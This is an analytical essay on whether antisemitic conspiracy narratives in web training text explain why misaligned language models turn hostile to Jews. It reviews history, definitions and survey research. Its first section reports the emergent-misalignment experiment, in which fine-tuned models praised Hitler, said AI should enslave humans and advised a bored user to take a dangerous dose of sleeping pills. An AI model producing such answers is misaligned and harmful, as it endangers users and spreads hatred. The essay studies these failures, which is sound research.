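# Antisemitic conspiracy narratives in web text and their pull on misaligned language models

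## The claim, its premises and the background it needs

Antisemitic conspiracy narratives falsely claim that Jews secretly cause events such as wars, epidemics or financial crashes. They circulate widely on the web, where companies gather the text used to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train their models not to repeat this material, but several models have produced text hostile to Jews when that training failed or further training undid it. Examples include a model that the company AE Studio tested and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, during its "MechaHitler" episode of 2025.

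In *Training large language models on narrow tasks* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained a model on computer code with security flaws and then asked it everyday questions. Some of its answers praised Nazis. The code contained no hate speech or political content, so the model must already have held the material it drew on. It is less clear why training on flawed code would bring that material out.

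People who hold a group in contempt usually judge its members to be dirty, stupid or dangerous. Antisemitism online often adds a story that Jews secretly control events, which writers use to explain things as different as a bank failure, a vaccine or a film. One proposed explanation for antisemitism in misaligned language models is that a model that has lost its trained values can apply this story to almost any subject a user raises. The idea is plausible, but it combines several claims, and a reader could accept some of them and reject the rest.

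### How a model acquires its values

A language model acquires its behaviour in stages. The first is pretraining, which uses a very large body of text, mostly from the web, called the pretraining corpus. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next becomes a little more probable, and it repeats this step an enormous number of times. The procedure itself does not reward truth or decency. To predict the next line of a forum thread about who runs the banks, a model has to learn how such threads usually go, just as it learns how recipes and encyclopaedia articles go. The resulting model, called a base model, will continue almost any text in almost any voice.

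Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations, and on judgements about which of several answers is best, until it answers politely, declines some requests and keeps to a set of values. How deep the change goes is an open question. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, suspects that it is shallow. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, Buyl describes a growing intuition among researchers that all current methods are "highly superficial".

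Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen dataset, usually to make it better at one job. A hospital might fine-tune a model to spot disease in scans. The dataset is many orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus, but fine-tuning adjusts the same internal numbers as the earlier stages of training, so it can change behaviour that the new examples don't cover.

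A persona is a character, with its own traits and views, that a model can adopt when it writes. A base model learns from the text of millions of web authors, so it can continue text written by a nurse or by a crank. Post-training makes the helpful assistant the default persona, but the others remain available to some degree. Researchers at OpenAI have found evidence that fine-tuning on bad examples can strengthen a toxic persona.

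### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues found their result by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they acquired in training. According to Quanta Magazine, a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment (roughly, its agreement with human values) at 40. The low alignment score led them to investigate further. The model refused to give them a napalm recipe, but it then gave disturbing answers to harmless questions.

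The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for a small piece of code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without comment or warning. For example, one user asks for a function that copies a file, and the assistant's code sets the copy's permissions so that anyone on the machine can change it. The researchers also removed hints that might have given the model a theme to pick up. According to the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature*, they deleted all comments in the code, inspected variable names and searched for security terms. "Kill" and "exploit" never occur in the data, and "payload" occurs five times, always inside an ordinary function call.

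After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, including what it wished for, what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make a quick buck and what to do about boredom. They sampled many answers to each question. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored every answer for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, and a similar check filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

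Some of these answers stated that AI should enslave humans. Others recommended a dangerous dose of sleeping pills to a bored user, or a contract killer to one who was tired of a husband. When the researchers asked whom the model would invite to a special dinner party, it chose Adolf Hitler, a "misunderstood genius", and the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, according to Futurism. Owain Evans (2025), who supervised the work, described admiration for the Nazis as "pretty common" in the answers in his talk *Emergent Misalignment*. Before publication, his team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The respondents found the actual results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

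Three comparison models narrow down the cause. The researchers trained one on the same kind of requests with secure code in the replies, and it showed no misalignment, so training on code is not enough to cause it. They trained another on the same insecure code but changed the users' requests to ask for vulnerable code and give a reason, such as a class on computer security. This model showed no misalignment either. They fine-tuned the third, a jailbroken model, to comply with harmful requests. It did comply, but it did not give malicious replies to innocent questions, whereas the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. The insecure-code model's misalignment is therefore different from a loss of refusals.

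Betley and colleagues infer from the classroom comparison that the outcome depends on the intent the model perceives behind the assistant's replies. One of *Nature*'s referees objected that this reads too much into the result, because a benign request may simply anchor the model in benign text, with no perception of deceit involved. Evans offers a mechanism that does not depend on which reading is right. A malicious assistant is more likely than a decent one to slip a security hole into code for a novice. Each training step makes the code in the dataset more probable, and making the assistant slightly more malicious is one way to do that. Malice confined to code would be enough, but every example in the dataset shows bad conduct, so none trains the assistant to keep behaving well elsewhere.

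The existence of the effect is not in doubt, but its size varies with the model and the questions. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers fell from 20% to 5.9% on a larger set of questions, according to Quanta Magazine. The critical referee pointed out that other models in the original study gave misaligned answers to about 3% or less of the questions that the team had registered in advance. Models trained on only 500 distinct examples showed little of the effect. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% on the main questions, and other groups have since produced rates of up to 40% in other models by training them on bad medical, financial or sports advice instead of code.

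Two follow-up experiments bear on where the Nazi material comes from. In the first, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had not been post-trained as an assistant. It answered every question with code, so they embedded their questions in a template for a small web application. In that format it gave misaligned answers at a high rate, higher than the post-trained version did. Post-training therefore cannot be the source of the behaviour, which leaves pretraining as the likely origin of its content. In the second experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, and it also became misaligned. This is weaker evidence on the origin of the Nazi material because the sequences included 1488, a neo-Nazi code, whereas the insecure-code data contained no such traces.

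The experiment establishes less about antisemitism than the headlines about Hitler suggest. None of the eight questions mentions Jews or any other ethnic or religious group, and the 20% figure covers harmful answers of every kind. Praising Hitler is also different from believing that Jews run the banks. Nazis are the standard example of evil in modern writing, so a model that had begun to play a villain might name them without having absorbed any conspiracy theory. Other answers fit this reading. The Decoder reports that the models named Stalin as well as Hitler among inspiring historical figures, and that their favourite fictional AIs included Skynet, which tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

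### Working definitions

Two definitions of antisemitism dominate research. Governments mostly use the *Working definition of antisemitism* (2016) from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, and more than forty countries have adopted or endorsed it. It describes antisemitism as a perception of Jews that may take the form of hatred, and adds eleven examples. A group of scholars wrote *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (2021) as an alternative, with a shorter core definition: "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews". Both texts link antisemitism to conspiracy claims. The IHRA definition mentions the charge that Jews conspire to harm humanity and its use to blame them for "why things go wrong". The Jerusalem Declaration places the fantasy of hidden Jewish power close to the centre of classic antisemitism.

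The IHRA definition and the Jerusalem Declaration differ over Israel. By the Jerusalem signatories' count, seven of IHRA's eleven examples concern Israel, and critics say these blur the line between hatred of Jews and criticism of a state. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, boycotts of Israel and comparisons with apartheid are not antisemitic in themselves. Every count of antisemitic incidents or posts therefore depends on which side the counters take.

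The definition of antisemitism used can have a large effect on a count. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that tracks antisemitism, recorded 6,274 incidents in the United States in 2025. According to its *Audit of Antisemitic Incidents 2025*, 45% of them related to Israel or Zionism. Since the Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, the ADL has included certain expressions of opposition to Zionism that it previously left out, which complicates comparisons with earlier counts. A definition can also lower a count. Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023), in *Antisemitic Messages?*, applied IHRA's definition to Twitter posts and noted that it excluded most of the Holocaust distortion that had spread since the Covid pandemic.

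The choice of definition can decide whether conspiracy looks central. Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, sorted 125,718 German posts about Jews or Israel from the months around the October 7 attack into 26 categories based on IHRA's text. On Telegram, stories of Jewish power and conspiracy were the largest category before and after the attack. On Facebook, the most common category after the attack was the accusation that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. A reader who does not regard that accusation as antisemitic would exclude much of the Facebook count but still include Telegram's largest category.

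Antisemitism here means hostility to Jews as Jews, whether open or coded. Figures that also include hostility to Israel need to be labelled as doing so. A conspiracy theory attributes events to the secret plot of a powerful group, and its believers hold it without good evidence. For example, Wiedemann and Wehrend's power-and-conspiracy category covers posts that credit Jews, Israelis or "Zionists" with exaggerated, often secret power over politics, the media, the economy or world events. A conspiracy-shaped prejudice is hostility to a group that rests on such a theory, as distinct from insult, contempt or disgust.

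### The six premises

The claim has six premises, and evidence for one does little to support the next. For example, even if the web were full of conspiracy theories about Jews, a misaligned model could still name Hitler only because he is the best-known villain in its training text.

1. Much antisemitic text online is an explanation of events, and not only abuse. The premise fails if slurs, threats and jokes make up nearly all of it.

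2. Other prejudices take this form to a lesser degree. If hostility to Muslims, migrants or gay people rests on secret plots just as often, the form cannot account for a special pull towards Jews.

3. Training corpora carry this text, and models learn its structure. A model might memorise slogans without learning a pattern that it can extend to new subjects. One of *Nature*'s referees asked Betley and colleagues whether pretraining data could explain their result, and suggested influence functions, a technique for estimating which training documents shaped a given output. They agreed that the question was a great one and left it to future work.

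4. Models whose values degrade attack Jews more than they attack other groups. To test this, researchers have to put the same questions about many groups to the same model. They also have to separate elicited hostility, which is aimed at a group that the question itself named, from unprompted drift, where nobody had mentioned the group. The insecure-code experiment made no such comparison.

5. They do so because of that structure. Jews might instead fare worst because so much text concerns the Nazis and the Holocaust, or because a model in a villain's persona imitates the most notorious villains it has read about.

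6. Changing the data would weaken the pull. The direct test is to train otherwise identical models with and without the conspiracy narratives, degrade the values of both in the same way and compare what they write about Jews.

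## What makes a prejudice conspiracy-shaped

Researchers can count stories of secret plots only if different readers can recognise them in the same texts. *CONSPIRED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) describes the supposed plotters in these stories as malicious, secretive and powerful, and notes that the stories incorporate the evidence against them. Coders, who sort texts by fixed rules, can take five criteria from this description.

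1. A hidden agent. The text attributes coordinated action to the group, or to leaders who act for it, and claims that they conceal it. The writer may use a code name such as "international bankers".

2. An intention to harm. The supposed plotters want to injure or subjugate outsiders, and do not merely look after themselves.

3. Power over institutions. They work through banks, newspapers, courts, schools or governments that appear to be independent.

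4. An event that the plot explains. The writer points to a war, an epidemic or a rise in prices and gives the plot as its cause.

5. A way of absorbing contrary evidence. If an inquiry finds no plot, believers conclude that the plotters control the inquiry.

Few short posts meet all five criteria openly. Someone who blames a bank failure on "the usual people" relies on readers to supply the rest, and coders will differ over how much to infer. Bates and colleagues had two trained annotators mark passages in 59 articles from conspiracy websites, using a similar list of traits. The annotators met weekly for 18 weeks to settle disagreements, but their agreement reached only 0.57, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The team had already merged two traits because the difference between them rarely showed in the text. Any count of conspiracy-shaped text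 therefore carries some uncertainty from the coding alone.

The criteria describe the shape of a claim, so a true claim can meet them. An accurate account of Watergate, a real plot by powerful people, would meet most of them. A claim of this shape becomes a prejudice when it blames an ethnic or religious group as a whole without good evidence. An allegation that the directors of a particular bank fixed its rates is not antisemitic merely because some of them are Jewish.

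Other kinds of hostility do not allege a secret plot. A post that calls homeless people useless expresses contempt, and one that compares migrants to vermin expresses disgust. A warning that refugees will rob the neighbourhood describes an open threat, since it attributes bad intentions to them but no secrecy or power over institutions. These attitudes can also be used to explain events. For example, people who think migrants are dirty may blame an epidemic on the migrants' supposed nature rather than on a plan. One text can combine several kinds of hostility, so coders need to be able to give it more than one label.

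### How the antisemitic version formed

Each of the oldest charges against Jews explained one kind of event. The blood libel, which arose in western Europe in the Middle Ages, was the false claim that Jews murdered Christian children to use their blood in Passover bread. During the Black Death of the fourteenth century, Christians accused Jews of causing the plague by poisoning wells. Both charges include a group acting in secret, an intention to harm and an event, but neither requires Jews to control anything. Levi points out in *Power, Politics, and Personification* that the blood libel does not necessarily attribute more power to Jews than to anyone else.

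The element of institutional power came from a story about Freemasons. In 1797 Augustin Barruel, a French priest, published a treatise that blamed the French Revolution on a Masonic plot and did not blame Jews. In 1806 he circulated a letter, supposedly from an Italian named Simonini, that placed Jews behind the plot. The letter was a fabrication, probably by police officials who opposed Napoleon's liberal policy towards Jews. It could rely on Barruel's earlier account of how a secret society could bring down a monarchy.

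Later writers blamed Jews for a wider range of events. In Russia in the late 1860s, Jacob Brafman claimed that the kahal, a former institution of Jewish local self-government, survived as a secret international network that was taking over Christian businesses and seeking political power. In France, the journalist Édouard Drumont's two-volume best-seller *La France juive* (1886) blamed Jews for the country's troubles since the Revolution, rather than for a single crime or catastrophe.

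*The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which a Russian newspaper first published in 1903, put the story in a form that could spread easily. The text purports to be the minutes of a meeting where Jewish leaders plan to rule the world. Its unknown authors lifted some 160 passages from an 1864 satire by Maurice Joly, in which a character who stands for Napoleon III explains how to dominate a country through its press and finances. They kept much of this plan but attributed it to Jews, as the Simonini letter had done with the plot Barruel blamed on the Masons.

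The forgers also left out nearly all the older charges, including the killing of God, poisoned wells and ritual murder. Their text lays out a plan in 24 chapters, covering loans, newspapers, schools, courts, religion and war. They gave almost no names or dates, so readers in any country can attach the plan to whatever is happening there. The plan's supposed authors claim to use democracy, tyranny and even antisemitism as tools. A critic therefore cannot refute the story by showing that Jews stand on both sides of a conflict, because believers already expect that.

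In 1921 *The Times* of London exposed the plagiarism in the *Protocols*, but this did not end belief in them. Barry Domvile, a retired British admiral who had founded a pro-Nazi association, knew that others had denounced them as a forgery. He still relied on them in a 1947 book and regarded the question of who wrote them as "immaterial". Nazi leaders used the story of a Jewish world plot to explain why Britain fought on in 1940, why Roosevelt opposed Hitler and why the alliance against Germany held together. They kept believing in Jewish power even after they had robbed Germany's Jews and driven them into exile with little difficulty.

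### Why Jews were cast in the role

Much of this plot came from texts about Freemasons and a French emperor, so the plot alone does not explain why people came to accuse Jews of it. Social psychologists have looked for an explanation in how people judge groups. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues proposed that people judge an unfamiliar group by whether it means them well and whether it can act on its intentions. The first judgement determines how warm the group seems, and the second how competent.

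Fiske and colleagues trace a group's reputation for competence and warmth to its position in society. People assume that high-status groups are competent and that groups they compete with are cold. Groups that seem incompetent attract pity if they seem warm and contempt if they seem cold. Groups that seem competent but cold attract envy. Fiske and colleagues give Jews, Asians and career women as examples, and they describe the idea of a Jewish economic conspiracy as an exaggeration of the competence that people already fear.

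This accounts for two parts of the story, ability and ill will, but people attribute both to many groups. W. W. Norton's *The Stereotype Content Model* gives approximate ratings from a representative sample of American adults. Jews scored 4.1 for competence and 3.1 for warmth, Asians 3.9 and 2.8, and the rich 4.0 and 2.5. Americans rated Jews as slightly warmer than Asians and much warmer than the rich, yet no comparable literature blames Asian Americans for starting both world wars. Being seen as competent is also different from being seen as secretly in control. *New psychological model explains why antisemitism emerges* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in six countries in which respondents attributed more power and more malice to Jews than to Asian people.

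The older theory of scapegoating held that frustrated people turn their aggression on a weak minority and then find reasons for it. Critics objected that it could not predict which minority they would choose. In *Sacrificial lambs dressed in wolves' clothing* (2002), Peter Glick, one of Fiske's co-authors, applied the idea of envious prejudice to the scapegoating of Jews in times of crisis. In the resulting model, as *Anti-Semitism in Poland and Ukraine* (Bilewicz and Krzeminski, 2010) describes it, people in shared hardship look for an explanation and commit themselves to an ideology that names a culprit. The envious stereotype can become that ideology because it depicts a group with both the ability and the wish to do harm.

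On this account, a helpless group makes a poor scapegoat. In *The Psychology of Anti-Semitism* (The New York Times, 2018), Amy Cuddy, another of the model's authors, quotes Glick's claim that scapegoat ideologies "must necessarily exaggerate the perceived competence" of the group they blame. People who believe their enemy is that capable can then see destroying it as self-defence.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Surveys by Bilewicz and Krzeminski linked economic hardship to belief in Jewish control among respondents in Poland but not in Ukraine. The Polish result is also hard to explain with any theory based on a group's actual position. Estimates of Poland's Jewish population ranged from about 1,000 to 50,000, so few respondents could have envied a Jewish competitor they had met. Most must have learned the stereotype from a tradition that survived after the Jewish community was largely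 gone.

Moishe Postone, a historian and Marxist theorist, looked for the source of modern antisemitism in capitalism. In *Anti-Semitism and National Socialism* (1980), he argues that racists usually credit a despised group with concrete power, physical or sexual, while modern antisemites credit Jews with an abstract power that they believe lies behind events without appearing in them. He describes a Nazi poster in which a fat British capitalist and a brutal Bolshevik commissar threaten an honest German worker from either side. The poster shows the capitalist and the commissar as puppets, with a Jew peering over the edge of the globe and holding their strings.

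The argument starts from Marx's distinction between a product's usefulness and its value in exchange. Every commodity has both, but in daily life goods seem merely useful and money seems to be the only bearer of value. By extension, workers and machines seem natural and productive, and capitalism seems to consist only of money, interest and finance. People whose lives industrial change has upended then attack finance but not industry. Because the system is abstract, they personify it as Jewish power, and the qualities they ascribe to that power (intangible, mobile, universal) are those of value itself. This would explain how the Nazis could denounce bankers and still glorify technology.

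Postone rejects scapegoat theories outright. In the last years of the war, while its armies were retreating, Germany still used vehicles to carry Jews to the gas chambers instead of supplying its troops. A regime that wanted only someone to blame would have had no reason to do this. The objection is weaker against Glick's version of the theory than against the older one, because leaders who sincerely believed that Jews directed the enemy's war might have seen murdering Jews as part of the fighting.

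Postone's account has gaps. Levi argues that the resemblance between value and the imagined power of Jews is only an analogy and does not explain why people would turn an economic form into a person. Levi also notes that Postone promises to explain why antisemites place Jews behind communism as well as capitalism, but his answer leaves communism out. Another critic, Michael Sommer, objects that Postone ignores the imagery of dirt, disease and sexual menace, according to Weekly Worker's *Abstraction and obfuscation*. This objection also matters for measurement, because if much antisemitism consists of disgust, the conspiracy story is only part of what a web corpus contains about Jews.

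The historian David Nirenberg treats the conspiracy theory as one late product of a broader habit of thought. According to *The Antisemitic Singularity* in the Jewish Review of Books, he holds that Western thinkers have for two thousand years used negative ideas about Judaism to define what their own culture should not be. In *Anti-Judaism*, he calls this habit "one of the basic tools" with which they built Western thought. The magazine gives the example of Paul's contrast between the letter of the law, which kills, and the spirit, which gives life. Later Christians associated Jews with the letter, and so with everything rigid, literal and unspiritual. A preacher can use this contrast without suggesting that Jews act in secret or cause any event.

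Nirenberg's view competes with the conspiracy explanation of what language models do. *Jewish Review of Books* raises the possibility that a system that finds patterns in the Western archive would be predisposed against Jews regardless of what it had read about plots. But the two explanations predict different output. A model that had absorbed the contrast between letter and spirit might describe Jews as legalistic or hard-hearted, but it would need to have absorbed something closer to the *Protocols* to blame them for a financial crash.

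Matthias Becker, who directs the Decoding Antisemitism project, takes a position between the two. At a conference panel in March 2026, Becker described antisemitism as "a recurring structure of explanations and beliefs", as paraphrased in Jewish Journal's *The Algorithm Knows* (2026). People have used it for centuries to make sense of uncertainty, power and change, and far-right and far-left movements each adapt it to their own audience. Becker added that AI systems inherit this structure from their training text. The description fits the history of the *Protocols* well, but it was a panel remark, and Becker offered no comparison with the way people talk about other groups.

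### Whether the antisemitic case is unique

Bilewicz et al. (2026) call antisemitism a "theoretically distinctive form of prejudice" in their introduction to a special issue on its psychology. That description is too loose to test, because it could mean that antisemitism is the only conspiracy-shaped prejudice, the one that most often takes that form, or the one whose story is used to explain the widest range of events.

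Hostility to Freemasons is the clearest evidence that antisemitism is not the only conspiracy-shaped prejudice. Barruel's account of the French Revolution has a hidden agent, a harmful purpose, control of institutions and an event to explain, and it appeared before the Simonini letter added Jews to the story. People choose to become Freemasons, so hostility to them is not an ethnic prejudice, but it takes the same form. Later writers often placed the Masons under Jewish command. Juan Tusquets, a Spanish priest who translated the *Protocols*, claimed that Jews used Freemasons and communists to undermine Christian Spain, and Domvile called Masonry the "executive partner" of Jewish policy.

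The Tutsi of Rwanda were an ethnic minority with high status, and extremists among the Hutu majority blamed them for the country's economic troubles before organising their mass murder in 1994. *Kangura*, an extremist newspaper, printed a supposed secret Tutsi plan to colonise part of central Africa, much as antisemites had circulated the *Protocols*. Bilewicz and Krzeminski report that Glick counts the Tutsi, the Jews of Weimar Germany and the Armenians of the Ottoman Empire as victims of the same process. The Rwandan story could be used to justify genocide without being especially broad. It explained the politics and poverty of one region, and people elsewhere did not use it to explain their own misfortunes.

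Chinese minorities in Southeast Asia are a harder case, because the accusations against them also contradict each other. In Indonesia, people have accused ethnic Chinese both of controlling commerce and of serving communist China. During the financial crisis of the late 1990s, rioters in Jakarta attacked Chinese shops and homes. Some of this hostility copied European antisemitism. In 1914, King Vajiravudh of Siam published an essay that called the Chinese the Jews of the East. Levi notes that the scholar Iyko Day has found that Asian people in North America are also credited with the abstract, mobile power that Postone thought was unique to the image of Jews. The idea of a plot behind both capitalism and communism is therefore not exclusive to antisemitism.

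Yet the story about Jews has also spread where hardly any Jews live. Malaysia has a large Chinese minority, but Mahathir Mohamad, a former prime minister, has repeatedly claimed that Jews rule the world by proxy. The best-selling Chinese book series *Currency Wars* blames the Rothschild banking family for the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Turkey's best-selling book of 2007 claimed that a Jewish conspiracy had installed Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a politician with roots in political Islam, as prime minister. Stories about the Tutsi or the Chinese depend much more on a local population that people can resent.

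Two theories about Muslims complicate the comparison. In *Eurabia* (2005), the writer Bat Ye'or claimed that European and Arab officials had been working together since the 1970s to subordinate Europe to the Muslim world. This theory is hostile to Muslims and conspiracy-shaped, but its supposed planners are not Jews. In 2011, the French writer Renaud Camus popularised the phrase "the Great Replacement" for the claim that elites are deliberately replacing white Europeans with immigrants, many of them Muslim. His version does not require Jewish planners either.

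Other versions of the theory cast Jews as the planners and Muslims as their instrument. Levi cites the marchers in Charlottesville, Virginia, who chanted in 2017 that Jews would not replace them, and the gunman who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue the following year because a Jewish charity supported Muslim immigrants. A coder would find two prejudices in the same text, fear or disgust towards Muslims and a conspiracy theory about Jews. Muslims are no safer for being cast as the instrument. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 named his manifesto after the theory.

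Antisemitism is therefore not the only conspiracy-shaped prejudice. Finding out whether it takes this form more often than other prejudices requires counting how often each one does. A collection of famous cases cannot show this, and neither can Wiedemann and Wehrend's count of German posts, because it covers only posts about Jews or Israel.

Only the claim about the range of antisemitic conspiracy theories holds up. Writers have used a supposed Jewish plot to explain plague, revolution, financial crises, both sides of a world war and the rise of an Islamist politician, in countries with large Jewish populations and in countries with almost none. They have also repeatedly added it to other conspiracy theories by casting Freemasons or migrants as its agents. None of the comparison cases has as broad a record, but historians have studied European antisemitism far more closely than most other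 prejudices and may have missed others as broad. This range comes from many authors over several centuries, and a typical antisemitic post might use very little of it and keep returning to banks, the media and Israel.

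## What research on conspiracy belief shows about hostility to Jews

Writers have blamed a Jewish plot for an unusually wide range of events, but their work doesn't show how conspiracy belief and prejudice are related in ordinary people. If people who suspect secret plots also tend to dislike Jews in particular, the same people will often write both conspiratorial and antisemitic text, and a language model could learn to associate the two. If they dislike every outgroup, or any group that seems powerful, the association is less specific to Jews.

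Psychologists measure general suspicion of conspiracies separately from belief in any one theory. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013) define conspiracy mentality as a person's general susceptibility to explanations based on conspiracy theories and offer a short questionnaire to measure it. Questions of this kind concern secretive and powerful actors but name no ethnic group. One is whether a few powerful groups determine the destiny of millions.

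Researchers then compare the scores with the same people's views of particular groups, usually by calculating a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

### Suspicion of the powerful

Imhoff and Bruder (2014), in *Speaking (un-)truth to power*, compared conspiracy mentality with two attitudes that psychologists often use to predict prejudice. Right-wing authoritarianism combines obedience to authority with a wish to punish people who break with convention. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society where some groups rank above others. In three studies with 854 participants in total, conspiracy mentality was associated with prejudice against powerful groups, which participants found less likeable and more threatening than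 weak groups. The other two attitudes were associated with the opposite reaction to power.

This suggests that people who distrust the powerful may come to distrust Jews if they have also learned the stereotype that Jews are powerful. Roland Imhoff later made the stronger claim that there is "an intrinsic affinity between conspiratorial thinking and anti-Semitic ideology". Studies in several countries had found a substantial correlation between antisemitism and conspiracy mentality, even when the questions measuring antisemitism didn't mention conspiracies and those measuring conspiracy mentality didn't mention Jews. Conspiracy mentality had little or no relation to prejudice against Muslims or Roma.

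Dyrendal, in *Conspiracy Beliefs about Jews and Muslims in Norway*, tested Imhoff's claim on a national panel of 2,133 people and a survey of 891 students. In both samples, conspiracy mentality correlated more closely with belief in a Muslim plot than with belief in a Jewish one. The correlations were small (0.18 to 0.29), so conspiracy mentality accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in either belief. In the national panel, 9.5% strongly agreed that Muslims were hiding a plan to take over society, and 4.0% strongly agreed with the item meant to measure belief in a Jewish conspiracy.

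Dyrendal thinks this is because Norwegians see Muslims as the more powerful threat. If so, conspiracy mentality predicts hostility to whichever group people believe to be powerful, and Jews are the main target only where the stereotype of Jewish power is strong. But the Norwegian items were poor measures of antisemitism. The item in the national panel was the claim that Israel controls American politics, which does not mention Jews. In the student survey, some respondents misread a negatively worded item about Jews, and Dyrendal reversed some answers to fit the same students' replies to neighbouring questions. The results cast doubt on an intrinsic affinity between conspiracy mentality and antisemitism but are too weak to rule one out.

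British data support a link between antisemitism and conspiracy belief. Allington, Hirsh and Katz surveyed a self-selected sample of 809 adults and then a representative sample of 1,853, according to Marginal Revolution's *What predicts anti-Semitism?* (2023). They found that predictors of antisemitism included belief in malevolent conspiracies, ethnicity and support for totalitarian government. Their antisemitism scale also includes hostility to Israel. They did not measure prejudice against other groups in the same way, so the data don't show whether the link is specific to antisemitism.

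*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a larger American survey from January 2025. The 2,432 adults surveyed rated their belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, other false theories and real conspiracies, such as the tobacco industry's concealment of health risks. Participants also rated how favourably they saw Jews, from 0 to 100. The more antisemitic theories people endorsed, the less favourably they saw Jews, with a coefficient of −0.24. The figures imply coefficients of only about −0.08 for other false theories and −0.05 for true ones.

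People who were more suspicious in general therefore felt only slightly colder towards Jews. The result was stronger for antisemitic theories partly because of wording, since all of those items except one on Holocaust evidence mentioned Jews or Israelis. To find out whether Jews are a special case, researchers would need to ask the same people about supposed plots by Muslims, Chinese people or Freemasons and compare how well each belief predicts dislike of the group it accuses.

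### A distinct part of antisemitism

Polish research suggests that belief in a Jewish conspiracy is partly separate from other antisemitic beliefs. Bilewicz, Winiewski and colleagues (2013), in *Harmful Ideas, The Structure and Consequences of Anti‐Semitic Beliefs in Poland*, used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. They found three groups of beliefs in a nationwide sample and again among 600 internet users: belief in a Jewish conspiracy, traditional religious hostility, and resentment of Holocaust commemoration.

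These beliefs predicted how much money participants gave in a donation task, and belief in the conspiracy strongly predicted support for discrimination, such as preventing Jews from buying Polish land. A person can believe in Jewish control without accepting the old charge that Jews killed Christ. A questionnaire that adds up all hostile answers would not show this difference.

Dyrendal analysed a 2017 Norwegian population survey and found that seven negative statements about Jews formed a single group rather than dividing in this way. Nine negative statements about Muslims also formed a single group. Respondents seemed to treat conspiring as one more bad trait of people they already disliked. The Polish and Norwegian results may differ because the Polish questionnaire covered religion and Holocaust memory as separate subjects. They may also reflect a real difference between the countries.

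The same Norwegian survey shows how hard it is to compare prejudices fairly. Dyrendal built a scale of conspiracy stereotypes for each group and compared it with reluctance to have members of that group as neighbours. The correlation was 0.39 for Jews and 0.63 for Muslims. The higher figure may reflect general hostility to Muslims more than belief in a conspiracy. Only one of the four statements about Muslims, that they want to take over Europe, came close to describing a plot, and another called Muslims more violent than other people.

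The Polish researchers Kofta, Soral and Bilewicz (2020) also studied when people come to believe in a Jewish plot. *What breeds conspiracy antisemitism?* describes this belief as a typical case of a naïve theory that can explain "all the bad things happening in society". The researchers distinguished uncertainty, not knowing what will happen in politics, from uncontrollability, feeling unable to influence it. People often have both feelings during political unrest, but only uncontrollability triggered belief in the conspiracy.

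This helps to explain the appeal of a hidden culprit. A forecast might relieve uncertainty, but someone who feels powerless may want to know who does have power. The finding does not show that people who feel powerless must blame Jews. In Poland, the story that Jews secretly hold power was already familiar. Elsewhere, people who feel powerless might blame a government, a corporation or another minority.

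### Where believers stand politically

Political research offers another test of whether general suspicion is enough to produce antisemitism. Hersh and Royden (2021), in *Antisemitic Attitudes Across the Ideological Spectrum*, surveyed 3,500 American adults in the autumn of 2020, most of them aged 18 to 30. The Forward's *Conservatives are more likely than liberals to hold anti-Semitic views* quotes their conclusion that antisemitic attitudes were "far more prevalent on the right". Overt antisemitism was two to three times as strong on the far right as on the far left, according to PsyPost's *Overt antisemitism is 2 to 3 times stronger on the American far right* (2022).

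The item closest to a conspiracy theory was that Jews have too much power. Levine's *antisemitism on the right and left* reports that agreement with it rose steeply from left to right, mostly because of young adults. Young people on the far left, however, were more likely than those in the centre or on the right to hold Jews responsible for Israel's actions.

By contrast, Imhoff, Zimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Conspiracy mentality and political orientation across 26 countries*, studied 104,253 people and found that general suspicion, or conspiracy mentality, was higher at both political extremes, with an overall tilt to the right. If suspicion led directly to antisemitism, the American far left should also have agreed more often than the centre that Jews have too much power, and it did not. The two projects used different samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that antisemitism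 also requires a political tradition that directs suspicion at Jews.

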